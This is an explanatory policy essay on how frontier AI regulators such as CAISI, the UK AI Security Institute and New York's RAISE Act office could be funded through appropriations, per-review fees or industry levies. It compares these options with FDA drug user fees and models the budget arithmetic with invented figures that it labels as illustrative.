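# Funding AI regulators: appropriations, user fees and industry levies

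## How money reaches a regulator and what a frontier AI regulator spends it on

A government can use general taxation to pay for oversight of the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It can also charge a developer for each review of its models, or bill every large developer annually whether or not a review is under way. Some proposals would give part of the work to an industry-funded private body. The choice affects how much oversight there is as well as who pays for it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied ten charges on regulated firms at six agencies and concluded in *Federal User Fees* (2015) that the total an agency collects can determine how much regulating it does.

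### What the money buys

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but a law needs a more precise definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers owe the state money under the Act.

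Testing is the most visible part of an overseer's work. Evaluators give a model tasks that show what it can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also examine the developer's safety argument, which is its written case that the safeguards are adequate for the model's capabilities. New York will require large developers to send its office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries will be due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule.

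Overseers also write standards and investigate incidents. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. In New York, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the office must review every report it receives.

Four public bodies do some or all of this work:

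- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their risks for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act.

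CAISI changed its name in 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its tasks under the new name. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only that September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, with enforcement due to begin in January 2027.

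### One dollar, five decisions

Before a regulator can spend money on testing a model, people have to decide how large its total income should be, who should pay it, how to divide the bill among the payers, who can authorize the spending, and how to handle a surplus or shortfall. Existing US regulators have settled these questions in very different ways, which GAO described as they stood in 2015.

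Who decides the total a regulator collects varies. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, decides how much that agency collects. Each year, Congress sets the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, and the SEC then adjusts its charge on securities sales to bring in that amount. For the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco programme, Congress wrote the yearly total into the statute.

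A regulator's money may come from taxpayers at large, the firms that request a service or approval, or a whole industry. Some agencies combine these sources, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it billed firms by the hour for licensing and inspection work specific to them and recovered other costs through an annual charge on licence holders. Dividing costs across an industry requires a formula. The OCC bases each bank's share on its assets, so small banks pay less. Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will pay "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, but it doesn't specify a measure, such as revenue or computing power, for calculating those shares.

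In US law, the power to collect a charge does not include the power to spend the proceeds. Congress can grant both in advance, and the agency can then spend what it collects without another vote. If Congress grants only the power to collect, the money accumulates. The Environmental Protection Agency puts its fees for certifying vehicle engines into a special fund, and officials told GAO that Congress had never released money from it for that programme. The fund, which also holds some other fees, contained $370 million at the end of fiscal year 2014. Congress can also make collection conditional. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, required the agency to refund the fees unless its ordinary funding from Congress reached a set minimum.

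The same rules also lead to surpluses and shortfalls. The SEC ended fiscal 2014 with $6.6 billion that it had collected over the years but could not spend. The OCC keeps a reserve it can spend, and drew on it in 2011 when it took over duties from an agency Congress had abolished. In 2013, GAO advised that when a regulator's fee income swings because of how the fee works, realigning charges with costs is usually the more lasting fix, with a reserve as protection against sudden or temporary swings.

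A regulator's three main sources of public money are appropriations, user fees and levies. An *appropriation* is a legislature's legal permission for a public body to spend a stated sum, usually for one year. A *user fee* is a charge for a particular service or decision, such as the review of one model. A *levy* is a compulsory periodic charge on every firm in a defined class, whether or not the firm asked for a review. Some laws call it an assessment.

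| Decision | Appropriation | User fee | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total? | The legislature | Nobody directly: it is the price times the number of reviews | The legislature or the regulator, usually from the regulator's budget |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The firm under review | Every firm in the class |
| How does the bill divide? | Through the tax system | By review or by hour of work | By a formula, such as share of revenue |
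| Who permits spending? | The legislature, in the same act | The legislature, in advance or year by year | The legislature, in advance or year by year |
| What of a surplus or shortfall? | Unspent money usually lapses; a shortfall needs a new vote | Income moves with applications; a reserve helps if the law allows one | The next bill can correct the error if the law allows it |

GAO groups both user fees and levies under "regulatory user fees", a term it says has no standard definition, but the two differ in an important way: how voluntary the payment is. Austin (2019), in *Economics of Federal User Fees*, separates charges that follow from a voluntary choice, like the entry fee at a national park, from taxes, which people are compelled to pay. A fee for a review that a developer requests is like the park entry fee. A levy is much closer to a tax, and a fee for a legally required review falls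 somewhere in between.

Appropriation differs from *authorisation*, a law that allows a programme and names a sum for it without providing the money. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill were enacted, CAISI would need an appropriation before it could spend the sum. Congress considers regular appropriations every year, and when it has not finished by the start of the fiscal year it may pass a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005) lists as a type of appropriation act. Different committees handle authorisation and appropriation, so moving an agency from fees to annual appropriations would shift responsibility between them, as Austin's Congressional Research Service report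 points out.

### Four tests of a funding arrangement

*Stability* means that the regulator's income survives shocks such as a failed budget vote, a year in which developers release few models, or the collapse of a large payer. The timing of a charge affects stability. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that annual charges on existing drugs and factories gave them predictable revenue, while income from new drug applications was harder to predict.

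*Scale* means that income follows workload. If the number of models doubles, or each one takes twice as long to test, the regulator should receive more money without waiting years for a new law. A very stable arrangement can still scale badly. A fixed sum guaranteed for ten years would survive almost any shock, but it would not rise with the workload.

*Independence* means that no funder can reward or punish a regulator's decisions. A regulator lacks it if a developer can stop paying, or a minister can cut its budget, in response to an unfavourable finding.

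*Leverage* is the power of paying firms over what the regulator reviews first, how fast it works and how strictly it judges. Less leverage is better. Firms can have leverage even when none of them can punish the regulator for a particular verdict. For example, each renewal of the drug fee programme has come with performance goals that include target times for reviewing new drugs, which affect every review without dictating its outcome. Over a long period, leverage may lead to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of the firms it regulates.

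A regulator can be independent of the firms it oversees without being independent of politicians. The US government allocates CAISI $10 million a year, so a developer cannot shrink the centre's budget by withholding a fee. But two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and one director had lost the job within days of being hired. Some critics feared that the White House might mute findings to suit the technology industry, which would give firms influence through politics that they do not have through fees. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

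The OCC, by contrast, depends for its income on the banks it supervises. It collects whatever its head judges necessary, and by statute the proceeds do not count as appropriated money, so Congress cannot use the annual budget to restrict it. Industry funding does not always free a regulator from political control, however. The SEC charges the securities exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body, but Congress still decides every year how much the agency may spend.

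### Few payers and mostly fixed costs

Two features of frontier AI make these tests harder to pass than they are in banking or medicine. The first is that there are few companies to charge. The OCC can spread its costs over every national bank, but few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and fewer still also clear a revenue threshold. In May 2026, CAISI expanded its pre-release model testing through new agreements with three firms, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, they make up most of the American frontier developers.

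With so few firms, *payer concentration*, the share of a regulator's income that comes from its largest payers, is bound to be high under any fee or levy. One merger or bankruptcy could remove a large part of the budget. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all called for outside testing in mid-2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. Concentration matters even when payers are this supportive, because a firm that wants a well-funded regulator can still want its own model reviewed first.

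Most of the regulator's costs are also fixed, staying much the same whether it reviews five models in a year or thirty. People who can test a model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities are scarce, and a regulator that dismissed them in a quiet quarter would struggle to rehire them. It also needs secure facilities for confidential material and access to large computers all year. New York's planned public testing centre at Binghamton University will rely on computing power from a state programme called Empire AI, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Such machines need building and maintaining before the first test runs. Writing standards and handling incident reports cost money even in a year with no reviews, when there is no applicant to charge.

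No AI regulator has a long enough record to prove that its costs behave this way, so the claim is inferred from what the work requires. It is consistent with GAO's finding that when collections drop at other fee-dependent programmes, costs do not necessarily fall in proportion.

### An illustrative regulator

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Imagine a regulator that costs $200 million a year. Of that, $160 million is fixed and pays for specialists, computing and secure facilities. The remaining $40 million goes on 20 reviews at $2 million each. For *n* reviews, the yearly cost in millions of dollars is

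160 + 2*n*

and the average cost of a review is that sum divided by *n*. At 20 reviews the average is $10 million, five times what one extra review adds to the regulator's spending. If the number of reviews halves to 10, the total falls only to $180 million and the average rises to $18 million. At 40 reviews the total is $240 million and the average $6 million. The formula holds only within limits, since at some point more reviews would require another secure site or a bigger computer.

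Five developers fall under this regulator. Their *covered revenue* is the revenue that the law counts when it divides a bill among them.

| Developer | Covered revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A | $80 billion | 40% |
| B | $60 billion | 30% |
| C | $40 billion | 20% |
| D | $15 billion | 7.5% |
| E | $5 billion | 2.5% |

Together they have $200 billion of covered revenue, so the regulator costs 0.1 percent of that. If they split the whole cost in proportion to revenue, A would pay $80 million, E would pay $5 million, and A and B together would supply 70 percent of the regulator's income.

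These figures are invented and are not an estimate of what a frontier AI regulator needs. The $200 million is twenty times CAISI's yearly allocation and about two and a half times the UK AI Security Institute's budget.

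## Paying for oversight from the general budget

General government budgets fund the main public bodies that test frontier AI today: CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Their funding therefore follows the same schedule as funding for courts and weather forecasts. In the US, funding can be cut, delayed or stopped at several points in that schedule.

### The American budget cycle

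The US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Planning starts more than a year ahead. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, drafts a request and sends it to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it and passes it to the White House budget office. The president then sends Congress one budget for the whole government. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June 2026, includes a timeline on which three budgets overlapped. Officials were reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money, Congress was working on the 2027 budget, and the administration had begun on 2028. If CAISI had discovered that month that new models took twice as long to test, the 2028 budget would have been its first ordinary chance to ask for more money, which would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest.

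An oversight body can lose money at the request stage for reasons unrelated to its work. NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for fiscal 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, this was $325 million less than the year before, and the administration complained that NIST awards had paid for curricula advancing "a radical climate agenda". MeriTalk later reported that the administration gave much the same reason for proposing a $993 million cut in 2027. A cut to NIST can also reduce funding for CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models.

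Authorisation is separate from appropriation, so Congress can fund a programme without an authorising law, as it did for CAISI in 2026. Such a law makes a body harder for a later commerce secretary to abolish. But if the authorisation expires or names a low figure, appropriators can treat that as a reason to limit funding.

The appropriations committees act next. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) explains that NIST's money is in the yearly Commerce, Justice, Science act, which also pays for the Census Bureau, the patent office and the FBI. Appropriators work within a total, so AI testing competes with all of these for funding. The House committee reported its 2027 version, *H.R. 8845* (2026), on 15 May. According to Gates and Szakal's figures, the bill would cut funding for NIST's laboratory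 programmes from $843.9 million in 2026 to $725.4 million, and any increase for CAISI would have to fit within that smaller sum.

Congress can also reject proposed cuts at this stage. A House panel refused the cut proposed for 2026, and the final act gave NIST $1.85 billion, more than twice the request. But about $663 million of that went to projects that members of Congress had picked, and funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly from $857.2 million.

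Under a stopgap, agencies keep their existing funding levels and planned expansions wait. The current one expires on 11 December 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that neither chamber had finished the 12 annual spending bills and that another stopgap, into February or March, was the most likely outcome. Lawmakers can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap. The White House has sent Congress a list of additions it wants, of which Trapnell names defence, a missile shield and wildfire suppression.

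If a stopgap expires with nothing to replace it, agencies can no longer legally spend money and must send home most staff whose work does not protect life or property. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. Congress finished the 2026 appropriations only at the end of January, according to the engineering society ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, so CAISI had no settled budget for roughly the first third of that fiscal year. Trapnell counts two further lapses during 2026. A lapse doesn't affect agencies whose annual act has already passed, so those two may not have affected CAISI, but one on 11 December would. Furloughed evaluators can't finish tests while the developer's engineers continue working toward a release.

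### What three governments pay

CAISI entered December 2026 on stopgap funding at its 2026 level, which was low. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 act. The statement directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less without departing from the statement.

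The administration wants to more than double the centre's budget for 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of CAISI's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. (Gates and Szakal reported $28 million.) The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including senior evaluation scientists at $169,279 a year. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, or four without it. By 2029 the targets rise to twelve with the increase, or five without it.

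Those targets provide a rough check on whether a regulator's costs are mostly fixed, in which case a bigger programme should produce each report more cheaply. In 2027, the budget per report would be $2.75 million without the increase and about $3.4 million with it. By 2029, if the budgets stayed level, both figures would be a little over $2.2 million. So NIST does not expect savings from size, at least at this small scale, though CAISI also does work that never becomes a published report.

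Britain plans further ahead, with the Treasury setting departmental budgets for several years at once in a spending review. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day spending up to 2028–29. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its budget of roughly $80 million a year is about eight times CAISI's. Parliament must still approve the money each year, but a government with a majority seldom loses that vote, and British agencies do not shut down when a budget is late. The institute can therefore offer a scientist a three-year job with some confidence. The arrangement is less flexible, though, because a sum settled in 2025 reflects how much testing ministers expected then, and a minister who wants to give the institute more before the next review must usually take the money from something else.

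The EU AI Office is part of the Commission and has no annual budget vote of its own. Its staff and projects are funded from the Commission's administrative spending and EU digital programmes, under seven-year ceilings agreed by governments and the European Parliament. The current ceilings, which run to the end of 2027, were settled more than three years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the Commission had to find money for the office within existing plans. If the EU fails to agree a yearly budget on time, though, a treaty rule lets it spend about a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month without a vote.

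### Large authorisations and unfunded duties

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment before formal introduction. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million for it in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and $100 million would be nearly 14 percent of the funding for NIST's laboratory programmes in the House's 2027 appropriations bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reads the draft as moving CAISI out of NIST. That would end its direct competition with the laboratories for funding, but it would still need its own line in the same crowded appropriations act.

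The draft's second source of money is fees. CAISI would license *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that audit developers, and could charge them fees. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* mentions only these licence fees, but the draft also lets the director charge large frontier developers, up to the cost of CAISI's work under the Act. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without another vote. If Congress enacted the draft but appropriated nothing, CAISI could in principle still charge the developers.

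| Money for CAISI | Origin | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Continues at that level under the stopgap |
| $27 million | Administration's fiscal 2027 request | Congress has not finished the 2027 act |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Needs enactment and then an appropriation |
| Fees, up to the cost of the work | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Need enactment, then a fee rule from the director |

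Both sources would be short-lived. The section that creates CAISI and lets it charge fees would expire three years after enactment. The sponsors also want to pay technical experts above the civil service scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, but someone hired in the second year would join an agency whose legal basis would expire within two years.

Other bills create duties but are vaguer about who pays for them. Senator Mark Warner's package of July 2026 includes a bill that would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model at least 21 days before release. NIST would have to run a public registry of frontier models and host a board that designs the tests. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes fines of at least $100,000 a day for developers that withhold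 access, but mentions no appropriation or fee for the testing. Fines could not pay for it unless Congress let the agencies keep them, and a regulator funded by fines would have no income if everyone complied. The bill also leaves open what happens if the NSA has not finished after 21 days. Since release would not depend on the test, an understaffed NSA would presumably leave some models untested.

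An older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have spread the staffing burden across agencies. It proposed a review office in the Commerce Department and would have required eight named agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, to lend it at least one employee each for a year or more. Borrowed staff make an office less dependent on a single budget line. But the requirement could have been met with as few as eight people, and the lending agencies would have had good reason to want their best staff back.

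### A budget cut as a permission to release

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published in June 2026, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and appropriate enough money for it to test models, write standards and certify private assessors. Once CAISI had the expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

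The law would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would then have no finding to publish or answer before release, so the public would lose that information. The developer's other duties, such as yearly outside audits and incident reports, would remain.

Under this rule, the size of the appropriation decides how many models the requirement really covers. The illustrative regulator from the previous section costs 160 + 2*n* million dollars a year for *n* reviews, or $200 million for 20. Suppose Congress cuts its budget by 10 percent, to $180 million, and the fixed costs stay put. Then

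160 + 2*n* = 180, so *n* = 10.

The 10 percent cut would halve the number of reviews. Ten models a year would reach the public without a completed evaluation, even though Congress never voted to relax the rule. A 20 percent cut would end reviews entirely, and a shutdown would have a similar effect for as long as it lasted. OpenAI does not propose a length for the deadline, but if it were 21 days, as in Warner's bill, and kept running through a shutdown, a shutdown as long as the one in 2025 would outlast two full review periods. The requirement also would not begin until CAISI had enough capacity, so it would never take effect if Congress never funded that capacity.

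OpenAI gives two reasons for the default. It wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive versions of a model and learning from their use, and it wants several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper. Events that month strengthened another argument for the default. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company, without due process, to withdraw the model from the public. A government that can act this abruptly could also hold back a disfavoured company's model by reviewing it slowly or underfunding the reviewers. A deadline with automatic release removes that option, and it prevents an unrelated dispute in Congress from blocking every new model.

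The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published an objection under the same title. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, and that releasing a model because the regulator is busy reverses the usual logic of precaution. Khan accepts that publicity and later liability may be sufficient discipline for most risks, but they fail for the worst ones because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Khan does not think $100 million a year would solve the problem either. Running tests takes fairly little computing power, but CAISI would have to compete with industry for scarce experts and build secure facilities for classified work.

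Khan suggests either funding CAISI in step with its workload or changing the default to a time-limited extension. An extension would work well for a shutdown or a sudden cluster of releases, but it would do little about a lasting budget cut. If 20 models arrive each year and the regulator can review 10, the queue grows by 10 a year, and before long the extensions run out too. The remedy would then have to be more funding or a rule that no model is released without a review, and that rule would give Congress and the White House the power over releases that OpenAI wants to deny them. Khan concedes that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. On balance, the extension looks like the better default, provided that the law stops the clock during a shutdown and caps the total delay, because it covers the most likely failures and delays a developer by only some weeks.

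### Arguments over taxpayer funding

Accountability is the most familiar argument for paying regulators out of taxes. Legislators who approve the money can summon the director to explain how it was spent, and the public can read in NIST's request how many positions and reports $27 million should fund. In practice there is less scrutiny, because members vote on a single act that also funds the FBI and the census. CAISI was mentioned only in a phrase in the statement accompanying the 2026 act, and that phrase is unlikely to have decided anyone's vote.

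An appropriation also means that the regulator does not depend on the companies it oversees for money. Khan argues for direct government testing partly for this reason, saying that with about five frontier developers, officials could do the assessments themselves and avoid assessors whom the developers pay. CAISI still depends on developers for access to their models, because its testing agreements are voluntary and a company that dislikes its findings can stop handing over models. Only a legal duty to give access would fix this, regardless of how the regulator is funded.

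If testing prevents a biological attack or a crippled power grid, it protects many people who never used the model, which is the usual reason to fund something from general taxation. One objection is that developers create the risk and can afford the bill, which for the illustrative regulator comes to 0.1 percent of their covered revenue. Bullock's case for building federal expertise early is a better argument for taxpayer funding. Bullock expects that serious regulation may be needed within ten years, possibly within two, and that an agency cannot acquire the necessary skills in days or months. Congress can appropriate money now, before any law specifies which companies must pay.

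The main worry about appropriations is political retaliation. A body that depends on them must ask for money each year from politicians its findings may embarrass. Congress shielded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from this by funding it through the Federal Reserve. Defenders of appropriations can point out that Congress protected NIST from the president in 2026 by refusing the cut he wanted. But Congress protected the total, and the administration still has a large say in what the money is for. Of the increase requested for CAISI in 2027, $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Bullock also doubts that the Commerce Department would treat AI oversight as a top priority, given Secretary Howard Lutnick's scepticism about AI safety concerns.

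Appropriated budgets grow slowly, though not always for lack of will. The 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to almost two and a half times its base, but two months into the fiscal year, Congress had still not passed the act that would provide the money. The number of models to test can grow in the meantime. If releases doubled to 40 a year, the illustrative regulator could still review only 20 of them on a flat budget. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would help a little by letting CAISI keep unspent appropriations from one year to the next, so it could use money left over from a quiet year in a busy one, provided there is a quiet year.

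Finally, a company can influence a regulator's budget without paying the regulator, by lobbying the committees that set it. So far this lobbying has mostly been for larger budgets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led a coalition letter for higher NIST appropriations whose two dozen signatories included AI companies. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) later asked the appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully in 2027. Such public letters are fairly harmless because opponents can read and answer them, but a private request to keep a budget flat is much harder to notice and needs no new law to succeed.

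OpenAI's missed-deadline rule would give companies a motive to make that request. When a product cannot be sold until a regulator approves it, an underfunded regulator delays companies, so they have a reason to want it well staffed. If a missed deadline led to automatic release, a company in a hurry would gain from an underfunded regulator. OpenAI's blueprint would partly offset this by also barring federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer with large government contracts would still want its evaluation finished, but one that sells mainly to consumers would have much less reason to care.

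## Charging a fee for each review

If a regulator charges a fee for each review and developers submit twice as many models, it collects twice as much without asking Congress for a larger budget. People who want a licensing agency for AI have pointed to the fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under PDUFA. But the FDA aims to collect only a fifth of that money from companies applying for a review. The rest comes from an annual charge on drugs it has already approved, and a regulator with high fixed costs would have trouble covering them without a similar charge.

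### When the number of reviews changes

The illustrative regulator has fixed costs of $160 million a year and spends another $2 million on each review. If it expects 20 reviews and charges $10 million for each, it collects the $200 million it needs. The table shows what happens when that forecast is wrong, both under this charge and if the regulator instead charges $160 million in annual fees plus $2 million a review.

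| Reviews in the year | Cost | Income at $10 million a review | Balance | Income with the annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $184 million | $120 million | –$64 million | $184 million |
| 20 | $200 million | $200 million | 0 | $200 million |
| 30 | $220 million | $300 million | +$80 million | $220 million |

Under the simple fee, each review brings in $10 million but adds only $2 million to costs. For *n* reviews the balance, in millions of dollars, is

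10*n* − (160 + 2*n*) = 8*n* − 160.

With 12 reviews, fees fall short of the regulator's costs by more than a third, and it would have to dismiss evaluators it will need when submissions recover. With 30, it has charged developers $80 million too much if the law limits it to *cost recovery*, which means setting charges to match its spending. Raising the fee after a bad year could worsen the shortfall, because covering the cost of 12 reviews would take $15.3 million each and some developers might respond by submitting fewer models.

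With only five payers, one company's plans can unbalance the regulator's budget. Suppose each developer normally submits four models a year and one developer postpones all four. The regulator loses $40 million in fees and saves only $8 million in costs. The simple fee also gives the regulator an incentive to classify a small update as a new model or demand a second review, because an extra submission leaves it $8 million better off.

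The annual fee removes both problems. Income becomes 160 + 2*n*, which is the regulator's cost formula, so the two match whether there are 12 reviews or 30. If a developer puts off four models, the regulator's income and costs both fall by $8 million. They match only while the fixed costs stay the same, and the annual part is a levy, since developers owe it even if they submit nothing. Someone must also decide how to divide it among developers. Equal shares of $32 million would take 0.04 percent of developer A's covered revenue and 0.64 percent of developer E's.

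### How the FDA sets its drug fees

The FDA starts with a revenue target and works back to the price of a review. The formula is in the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, and the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) works through it:

| Part of the target | Fiscal 2026, $ million (rounded) | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,434.4 | Carries forward most of the previous year's target |
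| Inflation | 72.2 | Higher pay and prices |
| Hiring and retention | 4.0 | Scientific and technical staff |
| Workload | 0 | More capacity when forecasts show a lasting rise in submissions |
| New posts | 4.9 | Staff for commitments made at the last renewal |
| Reserve | 0 | Keeps between 10 and 14 weeks of spending in hand |
| Direct costs | 40.6 | Non-payroll costs of those commitments |
| **Target** | **1,556.0** | |

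Application fees must supply 20 percent of the target. For 2026 the FDA divided that share, $311.2 million, by 66.469, its ten-year average of fee-paying applications, to set a fee of $4,682,003. An application that needs no clinical data counts as half an application and is charged half the fee. The other 80 percent comes from annual "programme fees" on approved drugs. The FDA set these at $442,213 per product, based on an estimated 2,815 products. For fiscal 2027 the application fee fell 1.7 percent to $4,600,753 and the programme fee fell 5.7 percent to $416,857, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

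Splitting the target this way has kept the FDA's income fairly steady while applications have swung widely, from the equivalent of 82 full fees in 2015 to 45 in 2022. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* shows that application fees for 2023 brought in $160 million, 39 percent less than their $262 million share of the target. Part of the gap arose because the agency had mistakenly left refunds in its past counts, so it divided by too large a number and set the fee too low. Total fees for that year were still less than 4 percent short, because the annual fees brought in slightly more than planned. The FDA pools the two kinds of fee, and the money also pays for meetings with companies, inspections and monitoring of drugs already on sale.

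The workload adjustment lets income grow between renewals of the law. The FDA forecasts submissions, estimates the staff it would need, asks managers whether they could use the money that year, and converts the result into dollars. The adjustments have been small so far, and the largest since 2023 was $23.9 million in 2024, or 1.7 percent of that year's target.

Hiring has limited the FDA more than money has. The agency planned to fill 82 of its new posts in 2025 but filled 24. It also expected its reserve to pass the 14-week ceiling by the end of 2026, which would require it to cut fees. An AI regulator that competes with developers for the same specialists could easily have the money to hire evaluators but be unable to find them.

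PDUFA also waives the fee for a company's first application if the company has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. Headcount would be a poor test for AI, because a developer with a few hundred employees may have billions of dollars to spend on computing. Applications for rare-disease drugs are usually free as well. A company whose application the FDA rejects can normally resubmit it without paying again, so the agency doesn't earn a second fee by rejecting it.

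Congress set minimums for public funding so that fees would add to it rather than replace it. The FDA must refund its fees if its appropriation falls below one minimum, and it must also spend a minimum amount of non-fee money on drug review, which was $295 million in fiscal 2026 and is $303 million in fiscal 2027. Both minimums start from 1997 levels and rise with inflation. When appropriations are tight, the FDA may have to cut other work to meet the spending minimum. Agency employees feared this would happen under the House's 2026 funding bill, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*. A similar minimum for CAISI would protect very little funding if Congress based it on the current $10 million. A much higher minimum might lead NIST to take the money from its laboratories.

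### Performance goals and the 2027 renewal

The FDA's power to charge drug fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the drug industry over the fees and "performance goals" for its reviews, as Mondaq's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* explains. Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. Under the latest draft of the "commitment letter" that sets out the goals, the FDA would respond within 90 days to 90 percent of companies' plans for assessing special safety programmes for risky drugs. Such targets have helped speed up drug reviews, but their effects on safety are disputed.

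The current fees run out at the end of September 2027. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that industry negotiators described 127 negotiating sessions for the next version. Patient and consumer groups had separate consultation meetings. At the seventh, a half-hour online meeting in May 2026, officials confirmed that the talks with industry were over, according to the FDA's (2026) summary.

Companies also bargained over what the fees should reward. The talks began with a proposed $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trial overseas. By April, that had become a $2 million discount for running it in the US, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The version published in August would halve the application fee for drugs with at least one early-stage US trial begun after 1 October 2027. It would also limit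 the small-company waiver to American firms, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If Congress keeps the rule that application fees must supply a fixed share of the target, applicants without a US trial will pay more to make up for the discount.

Public comments on the draft closed on 16 October 2026. The FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The proposal generally keeps the existing review-time goals for new drugs, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. Congress has renewed the programme every five years since 1997. A senior FDA official said the midterm election results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

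AI changes a lot in five years. The FDA discussed its current five-year commitments with industry and other groups in 2020 and 2021. An AI regulator that had agreed testing schedules with developers at the same time would have done so before ChatGPT was released, and those schedules would still apply today.

### Fees during a shutdown

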